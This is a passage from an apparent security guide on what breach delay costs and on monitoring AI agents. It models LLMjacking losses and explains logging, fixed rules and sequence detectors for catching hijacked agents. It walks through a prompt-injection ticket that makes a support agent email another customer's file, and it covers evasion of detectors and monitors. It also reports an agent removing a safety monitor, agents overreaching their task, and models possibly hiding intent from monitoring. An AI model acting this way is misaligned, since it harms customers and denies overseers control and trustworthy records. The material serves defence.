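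The way IBM counts costs also ties them to time, because its "detection and escalation" category includes the investigation, and a longer investigation usually costs more. But an organisation may incur that cost after the intruder has gone, while its lawyers and forensic specialists work out whose records were in the stolen files. Disabling the intruder's account a day earlier wouldn't necessarily shorten that work.

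The yearly figures don't show a steady relationship either. Between 2021 and 2024 the average breach shortened from 287 days to 258, while its average cost rose from $4.24 million to $4.88 million. In 2025 both fell, and IBM credited faster containment. In 2026 the average length rose by only six days and the cost by $550,000, or more than $90,000 for each extra day. Inflation, fines and changes in the sample probably explain more of these movements than speed does.

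IBM also expresses the 2026 average as $1,100 an hour, which is roughly $4.99 million spread over the 183 days before identification. Much of that money, such as the cost of notifying customers, is due however quickly the organisation acts, so $1,100 is not the amount saved by finding a breach an hour sooner.

IBM's averages imply that an hour of delay costs at most a little over $600, even if delay caused the entire $1.33 million gap in average cost between breaches lasting more than 200 days and shorter ones. The averages are consistent only if about half the breaches fell into each group. Since the overall mean was 247 days, the long breaches must have lasted over 90 days more than the short ones on average. Dividing the gap by 90 days gives about $15,000 a day.

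### The sample, and the defenders' reply

IBM acknowledges that the study's sample isn't random, so nobody can calculate margins of error for the results. The researchers didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs, and they believe the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. Some costs, including the value of lost customers, are extrapolations.

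The 2025 study also covered only breaches with between 2,960 and 113,620 compromised records. This keeps the largest breaches from dominating the average, but it excludes the ones that early containment would be most valuable in preventing. The largest breaches can account for most of the people affected. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counted 1,969 breaches in the United States in the first half of 2026, affecting at least 343 million people, and a single attack on the Canvas learning system accounted for nearly 80 per cent of those people.

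A limit on the number of records leaked doesn't limit cost, because a company can lose a lot of money to downtime even when few records leak. About 300 of the 602 breaches lasted more than 200 days. A single $100 million loss among them would raise that group's average by about $330,000, which is a quarter of the gap between the longer and shorter breaches. Medians would show how much a few such losses matter, but the headline comparisons use means.

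IBM offers a plausible explanation for the figures. Bettencourt, speaking for the company to CyberScoop (2025), argued that shorter breaches mean less disruption and fewer chances for attackers to reach sensitive systems or data. The gap has also appeared in each of the last three editions, with different organisations each time. Differences in the size and type of breach could produce the same pattern every year, but delay probably explains at least part of it.

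IBM's other main evidence concerns defenders' use of AI and automation. Underhill reports that breaches at organisations that used these tools extensively were 65 days shorter and cost $1.93 million less than breaches at organisations that used none. That is almost $30,000 for each day saved, twice the maximum implied by the gap at 200 days, so some of the saving must come from differences other than shorter breaches. Organisations that can afford these tools probably also have better backups, narrower permissions and more staff.

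Delay probably adds to the cost of most breaches, but the study doesn't establish by how much. It also provides almost no evidence about the value of responding in one hour instead of twelve, because a breach of either length would count as extremely short.

### Evidence from outside the study

Research based on other data suggests that IBM's averages are a poor guide to the cost of a typical incident. Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016) used a commercial database of about 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost less than $200,000. For data breaches alone, the mean was close to $6 million, but the median was about $170,000. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) also found typical losses of around $200,000, but one incident in ten cost more than $20 million.

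These losses are so uneven that early containment may be valuable mostly for preventing a rare catastrophe. Neither study tests that directly. Romanosky related cost to factors such as a company's revenue and the number of records involved, but not to how long the breach lasted.

Insurance claims could provide a better test, because an insurer knows what it paid. The insurer Allianz Commercial said in *Cyber security trends 2023* that a breach that isn't detected and contained early can cost 1,000 times as much as one that is. This comparison has the same weakness as IBM's. Many intrusions that staff stop on the first laptop would never have become disasters, so their low cost isn't entirely due to the quick response. Claims also leave out losses too small to exceed the policy's deductible. A fair comparison would need intrusions that had reached the same stage, with the time of entry, the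 time of containment and the full loss for each.

In a ransomware attack, a company's systems still work until the attackers encrypt its data, after which they may be down for weeks. *The State of Ransomware 2025*, a survey of attacked organisations by the security company Sophos, puts the share that stopped the attack before any encryption at 44 per cent. Defenders can therefore often act in time to avoid the outage. However, the organisations that did so probably had better security to begin with, and the attackers may have copied data before anyone stopped them.

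### Harm that grows steadily

Without good data on the average value of an hour, a defender can still reason from how a particular kind of harm grows. Some harm increases at a constant rate for as long as the intruder has access. If the rate is r, the harm after time t is

H(t) = r × t

and every hour of delay costs the same.

Stolen access to AI models is a good example. Companies pay cloud providers for each request their software sends to a language model. An attacker with stolen credentials can send requests at the company's expense or sell the access to others. Researchers at the security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking in 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*.

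The bills have since grown. Google and Mandiant saw charges above $100,000 in a single day in 2026, and totals at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. At $100,000 a day, each hour costs about $4,200, so cutting off the thief after one hour instead of 24 saves about $96,000. A faster response also saves money late in the theft, since cutting off the thief on the ninth day instead of the tenth saves $100,000.

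In some cases, losses probably grew much faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month. The attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. If the whole bill came from those hours, the victim was losing around $125,000 an hour. *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), from the Polish business site Infor.pl, gives the same two numbers but doesn't attribute the full bill to the eight hours.

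Claims of even faster losses need more care. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns of $100,000 bills "in minutes", but in the passage it quotes, Google says only that one group "quickly" ran up that amount.

The provider treats the thief's requests as normal use, so a company that doesn't watch its spending may first learn of the theft from the invoice. Some attackers test stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alert. A daily spending alert would reveal large charges much sooner, though at Jet Night's apparent rate a day is too long to wait.

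A usage limit can reduce the loss even if no one detects the theft. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a case from CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before automatic rate limiting held back the rest. At that rate, the attacker would have sent about six million in an hour.

Attackers have found ways around such limits. In one case that TechRadar quotes from Google's report, an attacker kept creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud so that no account used its allowance for long. A limit on the organisation's total spending would be harder to avoid, but it could also cut off the organisation's own agents once the attacker had used up the budget.

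An intrusion can cause losses beyond the charges. Help Net Security reports that one attacker also searched the victim's data warehouse for passwords and sensitive records, and another disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills. A team that replaces the stolen key and disputes the invoice may have stopped the charges from growing but missed a theft of data.

### Harm that arrives at once

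Other harm comes in a single event. For example, ransomware encrypts the servers, or a hijacked support agent emails other customers' files to a stranger. The harm is close to zero until the event, and stopping the intruder afterward prevents little of that loss, although a long outage can keep adding costs.

The defender usually doesn't know when the event will come. Let L be the loss it causes and F(t) the probability that it has happened by time t. The expected harm is then

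H(t) = L × F(t)

and moving containment from T₂ to T₁ saves L × (F(T₂) − F(T₁)) on average. The saving depends on how likely the event is to fall between the two times. In the campaign Kaspersky documented, that chance was small during the quiet fortnight and large in the final hour.

For the hijacked support agent, F(t) can rise from zero to nearly one within seconds, so money spent on checking its emails before they go out will save more than money spent on a faster response.

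### Harm that levels off

A thief who wants a company's customer records eventually has them all. The harm grows quickly at first and then slows as less remains to take. A simple formula for this is

H(t) = S × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where S is the most the company can lose, e is about 2.718, and τ (the Greek letter tau) sets the thief's pace. After one period of length τ the company has lost about 63 per cent of S, after two about 86 per cent, and after three about 95 per cent.

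The same formula describes an all-or-nothing theft at an unknown moment. If a thief who hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding each minute, and success takes an average time of τ, then the probability that the theft has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ). H(t) is then an average over many possible intrusions, and any one company loses either nothing or S.

Suppose S is $3 million. The table compares a fast thief (τ = 4 hours) with a slow spy (τ = 30 days). All the numbers are invented, but four hours is about how long intruders in Google's ARTEX campaign usually took to gain deep access.

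| Time until containment | Expected loss, τ = 4 hours | Expected loss, τ = 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $0.18 million | less than $0.01 million |
| 1 hour | $0.66 million | less than $0.01 million |
| 12 hours | $2.85 million | $0.05 million |
| 24 hours | $2.99 million | $0.10 million |
| 14 days | $3.00 million | $1.12 million |
| 183 days | $3.00 million | $2.99 million |

Against the fast thief, cutting response time from 24 hours to 12 saves a company only about $0.14 million, because 12 hours is already three times τ and most of the data has gone by then. Cutting it from 12 hours to one saves another $2.19 million.

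At time t, another hour of delay costs about (S/τ) × e^(−t/τ). For the fast thief, this is $750,000 an hour at entry, about $37,000 after 12 hours and less than $2,000 after 24. Faster detection therefore saves the most money when it allows containment within the attacker's timescale.

In the slow spy case, responding in one hour instead of 24 saves less than $100,000, while finding the spy after 14 days instead of 183 saves nearly $1.9 million. A company with this kind of intruder gains more from keeping logs for a year and searching them regularly than from having an analyst on duty overnight.

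Most companies don't know which intruder they will face. If the fast thief and the slow spy were equally likely, cutting the response time from 24 hours to one would save an average of about $1.2 million per intrusion, almost all of it from the fast cases. If AI agents shorten τ, a response time that used to prevent most of the loss may prevent almost none of it.

The formula describes only the theft. If the company has to hire lawyers and notify customers as soon as one record is stolen, that part of the cost is the same whether the thief has an hour or a week. Thieves also don't work at a constant pace. One who knows where the customer database is will take the most valuable records first, so early losses may rise even faster than the formula predicts.

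### How much to spend on speed

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. In slightly simplified notation, let v be the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing more on security, L the loss from a breach, and P(z) the probability once the company has spent an amount z. The net benefit of spending z is

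(v − P(z)) × L − z

The company should keep spending until one more dollar lowers the expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function P, the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss vL. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of losing $3 million, the expected loss is $300,000 a year, so the company should spend at most about $110,000 a year.

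The result assumes that the loss L is fixed and that spending affects only the chance of a breach. It also assumes that the company cares about average losses and doesn't pay extra to avoid a ruinous one, and that each additional dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. Even under these assumptions, the 37 per cent limit doesn't hold for every function that meets the model's general conditions.

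Money for faster detection works differently, because it mainly reduces the loss after a breach has begun. In the fast-thief example, the returns also increase before they diminish. Suppose each halving of the response time costs $40,000 a year and the chance of the intrusion is 10 per cent a year:

| Response time | Saving per intrusion | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours to 12 | $0.14 million | $14,000 |
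| 12 hours to 6 | $0.52 million | $52,000 |
| 6 hours to 3 | $0.75 million | $75,000 |
| 3 hours to 1½ | $0.64 million | $64,000 |
| 1½ hours to 45 minutes | $0.43 million | $43,000 |

A manager who judges one improvement at a time would reject the first halving, since it costs $40,000 and saves only $14,000. All five halvings cost $200,000 and save about $248,000. The best amount to spend in this example is almost twice the $110,000 limit, because the assumption of steadily diminishing returns doesn't hold. A sixth halving would save only about $24,000, so the company should stop at 45 minutes.

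The calculation ignores the cost of false alarms from responding faster. If acting within 45 minutes means needlessly halting the support desk every week, the company could easily lose the remaining $48,000.

### Taking control back without detecting anyone

Both calculations so far assume that somebody eventually notices the intruder. *FlipIt: The Game of "Stealthy Takeover"* (van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest, 2013) models what happens when nobody does. In it, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can move at any time, and moving gives that player control. Players find out who had control only when they move. A player's score is the share of time spent in control minus a penalty for each move.

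If a defender replaces an access token every 8 hours and an attacker steals the current one every 24 hours, with no link between the two schedules, each theft falls at a random point in the 8-hour cycle. The attacker then has a working token for an average of 4 hours a day, or one-sixth of the time. Replacing the token every hour cuts that to 30 minutes a day. More generally, when the defender's interval d is shorter than the attacker's interval a, the attacker has a working token for an average of d/(2a) of the time.

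Frequent replacement can also make the attack unprofitable, even if the defender never detects a theft. If the defender replaces the token every d hours, each theft gives the attacker d/2 hours of control on average. When stealing the token costs as much as an hour of control is worth, an attacker who steals it at regular intervals gains nothing if the defender replaces it more often than every two hours.

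In FlipIt, every hour of control is worth the same, which fits stolen AI access better than the theft of a customer database. For the fast thief in the earlier example, replacing the token every eight hours would still leave an expected loss of about $1.7 million per theft, even though the thief would keep access for only four hours on average. Replacing it every hour would cut that to about $350,000.

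The game also assumes that the defender's move removes the attacker completely. Issuing a new token does so only if the attacker had nothing but the old one. An attacker who has a second foothold, or a planted ticket still in the support agent's queue, regains control without making another move.

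## Recording what agents do and recognising an intrusion

Replacing tokens on a schedule limits some intrusions that nobody notices, but a team has to detect the others before it can end them. Help Net Security reports that WorkOS acknowledged it was slow to detect the unauthorised requests when a researcher's ARTEX agent accidentally entered its internal sales application. A team can detect such requests only if some system recorded them, and different systems hold different evidence of an AI agent's activity.

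### Where the evidence arises

When a planted ticket makes the support agent email another customer's log file to a stranger, the ticket's text enters the model, and the software around the model carries out the calls the model requests. The machine running that software connects over a network to the storage and email services. Each of these places can keep a record.

| Place | What its records show | What they miss | Who controls them |
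|---|---|---|---|
| Model's inputs and outputs | The text the model received and the calls it requested | Whether the calls ran, and what they did | The company, or the provider of the model |
| Software that runs the agent | Each tool call, its result, and any refusal | Use of a stolen token from elsewhere | The company, or the agent's vendor |
| Host (the machine) | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The reason for an action, and events inside online services | Whoever administers the machine |
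| Network | Addresses contacted, times, amounts of data | The content of encrypted traffic | The company's network team or its cloud provider |
| Identity and service logs | Which credential signed in and what it opened | The task behind the request, and who really holds the credential | The provider of each service |

Only the model's inputs contain the planted instruction as the agent received it. A company has these inputs for its own agents but not for an attacker's. iTnews reports that in one intrusion by Vapor Panda, ARTEX's planning agents took in roughly 1.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). A victim cannot see that text and has to look for evidence in the other four places.

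Records from an agent's software can be wrong about what a tool did. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and services. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) mentions an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every outgoing email to attackers. An agent's software would have recorded an ordinary email to one recipient, so the email service's own log was a better place to look for the attackers' address.

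A program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. Monitoring software on the host can record these calls without relying on the agent. The records are most useful for agents that run code, because a single tool call may start a script that opens 400 files, and the agent's software might record only that the script ran. The support agent's tools work on other companies' servers, so monitoring its host would record little more than encrypted connections.

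Host records can also reveal tampering with the agent's software. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's researchers found that a North Korean group, Midnight Neptune, had changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at cryptocurrency companies. The change made the program download a backdoor whenever a user started it. A log of tool calls could easily have missed the download, because it didn't depend on the model requesting a tool call. A good host record would show both the changed file and the new connection.

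Network records are easy to misread when an attacker uses a legitimate organisation's address. In the second quarter of 2026 Mandiant investigated an attacker who took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure and ran a group of agents from it. Help Net Security reports that the attacker stole thousands of third parties' credentials in under six hours, with the traffic passing through the victim's addresses. The other targets would have seen requests that appeared to come from an ordinary company.

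The service logs are the hardest for an intruder to avoid, because the service writes them no matter who sends the request. But they identify the credential, not the person or program using it, and an attacker may choose the credential's name. Midnight Neptune created access tokens on GitHub and named them after Microsoft Copilot. An administrator skimming the list of tokens could have thought they belonged to the company's own AI assistant.

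No single place is enough, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to watch an agent's behaviour across its tools, workflows and connected systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Comparing the records can also indicate why, in the first example, the support agent's token was used to read 400 customers' files in a minute. If the storage service logged 400 reads and the agent's software logged no matching calls, a thief is probably using a copy of the token. If the calls match and the agent had just read a ticket containing instructions, an attacker has probably hijacked the agent. If the calls match and nothing the agent read contains such instructions, the agent has probably exceeded its task.

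### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can delete or change the entries, and so can anyone who hijacks it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask whether reviewers can trust an agent's logs after an attack, since the attacker may have tried to hide the evidence. OpenAI has disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor from code, according to a report in The Verge cited by The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*.

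The company should therefore keep the log in a separate account that none of the agent's four tokens can open. The software around the model sends a record there before carrying out each call and adds the result afterwards. The log store accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the software that sends the records. If a coding agent maintains that software, a person has to approve its changes.

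A chain of fingerprints makes later tampering visible. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value that a program calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the value. If rₙ is the nth record and H is the function that calculates the fingerprint, then

fₙ = H(rₙ, fₙ₋₁)

so each fingerprint depends on all the records before it. Someone who alters record 5 also has to recalculate the fingerprints of record 6 and everything after it. An intruder with full control of the log store could do that, so the company should copy the latest fingerprint to another system every few minutes. The chain can't prove that a record was true when the software wrote it.

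The log also has to keep working during an attack. Several agents may hit different systems within moments of each other, and logging tools can slow down or fail under that load, according to a Cloud Security Alliance briefing summarised in Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. Fastly has an interest in this claim because it sells protection against heavy traffic, but a company can check it by testing its own logging under load. The company also has to decide what the support agent does when the log store stops responding. Pausing the agent keeps the record complete, but an attacker could then shut down the support desk by overloading the log.

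An agent's own account of its work needs to be checked against these records. A summary such as "I read the customer's log and answered the question" comes from the same model that may have followed a planted instruction. The summary can also be wrong by mistake, as when ARTEX agents reported cryptocurrency thefts that had earned their operator nothing.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it may help a defender understand why an agent made a strange call. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found early promise in monitoring this text but called for more work on how to do it. It also cites a warning that a system aware of monitoring could change its behaviour and give a misleading picture of its intentions. An investigator can use the reasoning to decide where to look,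 then check the service logs to confirm what happened.

### A complete record of one tool call

The record below is from the hijacking. The support agent is working on a ticket from an invented customer, Alder Ltd, and has just read a file belonging to another customer, Birch Ltd.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 18204 | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing record |
| Start and end | 3 November 2026, 10:14:07.212 to 10:14:07.695 UTC | Places the call in order with other logs |
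| Agent and host | Support agent, version 37, on server support-02 | Identifies other copies that may do the same |
| Model | Name and exact version | Shows whether a model update changed the behaviour |
| Run | 7731 | Groups all the calls for one ticket |
| Task | Ticket 5120, from Alder Ltd | States what the agent was supposed to do |
| Data the task requires | Alder's folder | Allows a rule to spot out-of-scope access |
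| Material already read | Ticket 5120; Alder's export log | Narrows the search for planted text |
| Tool and action | Cloud storage, read file | States what the agent requested |
| Target | Birch Ltd's folder, export log | Identifies the data at risk |
| Destination | The model's input | Shows where the data went |
| Credential | Storage token number 12 | Identifies what to revoke |
| Decision | Allowed under permission list 9, with no human approval | Shows which control let the call through |
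| Result | Success, 2.1 megabytes, fingerprint of the file | Shows how much the agent obtained |
| Service's request number | ST-88310 | Finds the same event in the storage provider's log |
| Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint of record 18203 | Exposes later changes |

The record contains the token's number and never the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could otherwise use it.

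Most ordinary logs lack the two fields about the task. Without them the read looks routine, because the only suspicious thing about it is that the ticket came from Alder while the file belongs to Birch.

If each record is 2 kilobytes, the support agent's 20,000 daily calls produce 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The full text of every ticket and file takes up more space and contains customers' private information. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to review logs while preserving privacy. The company could keep the full text in a more restricted store and put only its fingerprint in the record. But if it deletes the text after a month, an investigator who learns of the hijacking in the second month may never find the planted instruction.

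### Fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alarm when recorded actions meet conditions that someone has written in advance. The company could write this one for the support agent:

```
IF, within one run,
    the agent reads data that its task does not require
AND AFTERWARDS
    it tries to send anything to a destination
    that is not on the approved list
    and that it has not contacted in the past 30 days
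THEN
    hold that call and alert the person on duty
```

The approved list includes the email addresses in the company's customer records, because the agent has to answer customers it hasn't written to before. The rule needs some memory, since neither condition is enough by itself. The hijacking goes through it like this:

| Time | Tool call | Out-of-scope read so far? | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
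| 10:14:02 | Read ticket 5120 from Alder | No | Allow |
| 10:14:05 | Read Alder's export log | No | Allow |
| 10:14:07 | Read Birch's export log | Yes | Allow, and mark the run |
| 10:14:09 | Email Birch's log to an unknown address | Yes | Hold the email and send an alert |

The software has two seconds between the third and fourth calls, which is plenty of time if it checks the rule before each call. If the company instead applies the same rule to its collected logs every five minutes, the alarm can come up to five minutes after the email is sent.

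An attacker can get around the rule by first becoming a customer. The attacker's address then appears in the customer records, so the agent could send Birch's file there without triggering an alert. The company could hold every outgoing message after an out-of-scope read, whatever its destination. That would catch these messages but cause more false alarms, for example when a parent company asks about a subsidiary's files.

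A planted instruction could also split the theft across two runs. The agent saves Birch's file in its notes in the first run and emails the notes in the second. The rule is applied to one run at a time, so it never connects the two calls. Errico and colleagues propose tracking where data came from as it moves through an agent's work. If every copy of the file carried the label "Birch", the rule could still recognise the data in the second run.

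Attackers already adapt to rules that look for fixed features of their tools. Microsoft found that ARTEX's users change their source addresses and the text their software uses to identify itself to websites, Help Net Security reports. Two of the framework's default identifying texts sometimes remain, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*. Searching for them takes little effort and will catch careless operators, but their absence doesn't rule out an intrusion.

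### Baselines of normal behaviour

A baseline describes how an agent usually behaves, so defenders can detect unusual runs without anticipating each attack. They collect runs that staff believe are harmless, then choose what to measure, such as how many customers' folders the agent opens for one ticket. They also set a threshold beyond which a new run triggers an alarm.

Suppose that in 10,000 harmless runs the agent opened one customer's folder 9,950 times, two folders 45 times and three folders 5 times. An alarm at three or more folders would flag 5 of the 10,000 runs, a false alarm rate of 0.05 per cent. It would catch an agent reading 400 customers' files but miss the theft from Birch, which involves only two folders. Lowering the threshold to two would catch that theft but raise the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.5 per cent.

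Researchers have built detectors that learn more detailed patterns. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes one that derives constraints on an agent's behaviour from records of its normal runs and treats any violation as a possible attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a simpler measure, the rate at which an agent takes actions outside its role. A company could calculate this rate from the same records.

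Agents are harder to describe in this way than ordinary software. Errico and colleagues point out that nobody can determine beforehand exactly which tools an agent will use, and that its users want it to try another approach when something fails. A new model version or a new kind of ticket can suddenly change how the agent behaves. The company then has to collect another set of harmless runs, and if it includes a hijacked run by mistake, the detector learns to accept that behaviour as normal.

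A patient attacker can stay below the threshold. If each planted ticket causes the agent to take only one extra customer's file, no run opens more than two folders, and an alarm set at three folders would not go off. The company could add a measure over a longer period, such as the number of out-of-scope reads in a week.

### Models that judge a sequence

A sequence detector is a model that assesses each step an agent takes in light of the task and the sequence of earlier steps. Its developers collect many runs, mark which steps an attacker influenced, and train the model to recognise them. Reading Birch's log might be harmless in a run about a fault that affects both customers, but it's suspicious immediately after a ticket that asks for other people's files.

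*DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector of this kind that uses only the log of a run. It marks the step where planted text entered, the steps the agent took under its influence, and any planted instructions that the agent resisted. The detector has fewer than two million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a thousand times fewer than guard systems built on language models, so it should take less computing power to run on every ticket.

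Its main score is an F1 of 0.983. F1 combines a detector's precision P, the share of its alarms that are real, with its detection rate R, the share of attacks it flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

DriftNet found exactly the right entry points in 98.7 per cent of the attacked runs. To score how well it located the hijacked steps, the researchers divided the number of steps that were both hijacked and marked by the number that were hijacked, marked or both. If an attacker controlled steps 3 to 6 and the detector marked steps 4 to 6, the score would be 3/4. A perfect score is 1, and DriftNet averaged 0.979.

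It flagged none of 218 runs in which the agent had resisted the attack, and 2.9 per cent of "hard negatives", which are harmless examples that closely resemble attacks. The 2.9 per cent isn't a false alarm rate for ordinary work, where most runs are easier to classify.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) presents another detector, which examines the contents of tool calls as well as details such as their timing and size, and needs no access to the model's internals. The paper also summarises results for earlier detectors, which vary widely:

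| Detector | Reported result | Requirement or test data |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | F1 above 0.94 | Labelled templates for each scenario |
| MindGuard | 94 to 99 per cent average precision | Access to the model's internal attention weights |
| Temporal Attack Patterns | False alarms on 66.7 per cent of harmless data | 35,000 synthetic runs |
| Silent Failures | Up to 98 per cent detection | 16 measurements from each run |

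The scores come from different tests, so we can't use them to rank the detectors. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. At four calls a ticket, the support agent completes about 5,000 runs a day, and a detector that wrongly flags two-thirds of them would be useless even if it caught every attack. F1 is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Attacks are far rarer at a real support desk, so a larger share of the alarms there will be false.

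None of these measures includes delay, but delay determines whether a detector can prevent harm or only limit how long it lasts. A detector that waits for the whole run would report the theft from Birch after the email had left. To stop the email, the detector would have to judge the run from its first three steps, before the most revealing one. It may well be less accurate at that point than its score on complete runs suggests.

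An attacker who can study the detector may also find a sequence of calls that it accepts, such as several harmless calls between the out-of-scope read and the email. Before relying on a published score, a company should check whether the test included attackers who adapted to the detector. It can also run its own trial by giving testers the detector and a week to try to get a file past it.

Some designs use a language model as the judge. It can interpret an unfamiliar request better than a small detector can, but it takes longer and processes the same planted text as the agent, so an attacker may add a line addressed to the judge. For the support agent, fixed rules that run before each call are a better first layer, with a sequence detector to find what they miss.

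After an alarm, the defender still has to find the planted text. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a method that works backwards through the agent's logs from the suspicious call. It reconstructs which earlier calls led to that one, looks for the point where the agent departed from the user's request, and identifies what the agent had read there. In the example, it would trace the held email back through the call that read Birch's log to ticket 5120, which the staff could then remove from the queue.

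### An attacking agent and a hijacked agent look different

Outside attackers' agents are currently easy to notice. Microsoft considers bursts of traffic at machine speed the most reliable sign of the ARTEX framework, according to @IT. Several ARTEX agents try variations of an attack at once, and when one gets in, the framework immediately sends others to start the next stage. A service log may therefore show a failed sign-in, a successful one, a list of permissions and a request for stored passwords within a few seconds of each other.

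The agents also correct their mistakes quickly. In the intrusion where several ARTEX agents seem to have overwritten each other's work, one sequence of commands, errors and rewritten scripts left 240 log events. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* also describes agents listing more than 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and machines. In another case, they used a business application's notification feature to send test emails to over 1,300 employees. None of this required unusual malware, but few employees would have a reason to do it.

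Switching off security software or logging should also set off an alarm. Human intruders do this too, so it is a sign of an intrusion but not specifically of an agent.

The NCSC recommends logging many kinds of activity across a wide range of systems and watching each account and access token for unusual behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC also advises organisations to keep useful details out of error messages shown to outsiders, since an attacking agent uses those details to plan its next attempt. The full error can go to the internal log, which only defenders can read.

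Speed is a weaker sign of intrusion on accounts that belong to the company's own agents. An employee's account that makes 27 requests in 23 seconds deserves an immediate look, but the support agent may do that on a busy morning. The company needs separate limits for people and for each agent. Otherwise, a thief who steals the support agent's token can hide among its 20,000 daily calls.

A hijacked agent may show none of the signs of an outside attack. It signs in normally, works at its usual speed, and makes only calls that its permissions allow. The evidence is in how the calls relate to each other and to the task. In the theft from Birch, the agent read text from outside and just afterwards opened a folder unrelated to the ticket, and the data then left the company.

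An agent that exceeds its task can produce almost the same pattern. Errico and colleagues describe agents that expose secrets while fixing a fault, or look for another route when blocked, even though their calls are correctly formed and within the available policies. A failed read followed by a search for a more powerful key suggests this kind of overreach, particularly if the agent then uses the data only to finish its assigned work. Planted text points to a hijacking, but a ticket without any doesn't rule one out, because the instruction may be in notes the agent saved weeks earlier.

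### Quieter attackers and gaps in monitoring

Attacking agents may not stay this conspicuous. Google's November report anticipated "increased stealth and sophistication" as the frameworks and their models improve, according to Help Net Security. Google also expects defenders to have fewer clues to whether an attack was the work of AI, @IT reports. For now, Google's security team uses rules based on behaviour and volume to detect ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

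An attacker who slows an agent down to avoid detection also delays the attack. An agent capable of 1,500 commands an hour that slows to a person's 40 needs 37½ hours to do what it could have done in one. Detection based on volume can therefore give defenders time even when it no longer catches anyone. But an attacker running agents against 200 organisations at once may not mind the wait. Rules that compare an agent's actions with its task don't depend on speed, so they should remain more effective when an agent slows down.

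Many organisations are not ready to apply such rules. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring AI systems after release, and uncertainty about what to measure. Rao and colleagues' report doesn't establish how many organisations have each problem. Several of the problems would affect the support agent directly.

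Logs are often scattered across systems. The support agent's evidence is spread over at least four services, each with its own format and clock. According to one paper that Rao and colleagues cite, communication delays also make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that CISA advises organisations to bring security and operational logs together. The shared request numbers in the example record would help to match entries whose times disagree.

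There is also no mature, standard way to identify an agent across services. For the same agent, the storage provider may record only a token number, while the email provider records the support address. Until a standard exists, a company can give each agent its own tokens and keep a list of which agent holds which. The list won't cover AI services that staff use through personal accounts.

Rao and colleagues found that practitioners also lacked agreed baselines and thresholds, and reliable examples of correct behaviour to test against. A company can't choose sensibly between the two-folder and three-folder alarms without runs that somebody has checked. Checking a few hundred support tickets by hand would be tedious, but it is probably the cheapest improvement for a company that already keeps the records.

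One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring found an anomaly. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, said an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can take an hour. The NCSC advises organisations to decide before deployment who monitors an agent, who reviews incidents and who can stop the agent. For the support agent, this includes naming who will receive an alert at three in the morning about a held email.

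## Placing decoys that an intruding agent will touch

Someone woken by an alert about a held email has to work out whether the support agent did anything wrong. A decoy, or canary, gives a much clearer alarm because ordinary work should never involve touching one. A honeypot is a decoy that poses as a real system.

### Why contact with a decoy is strong evidence

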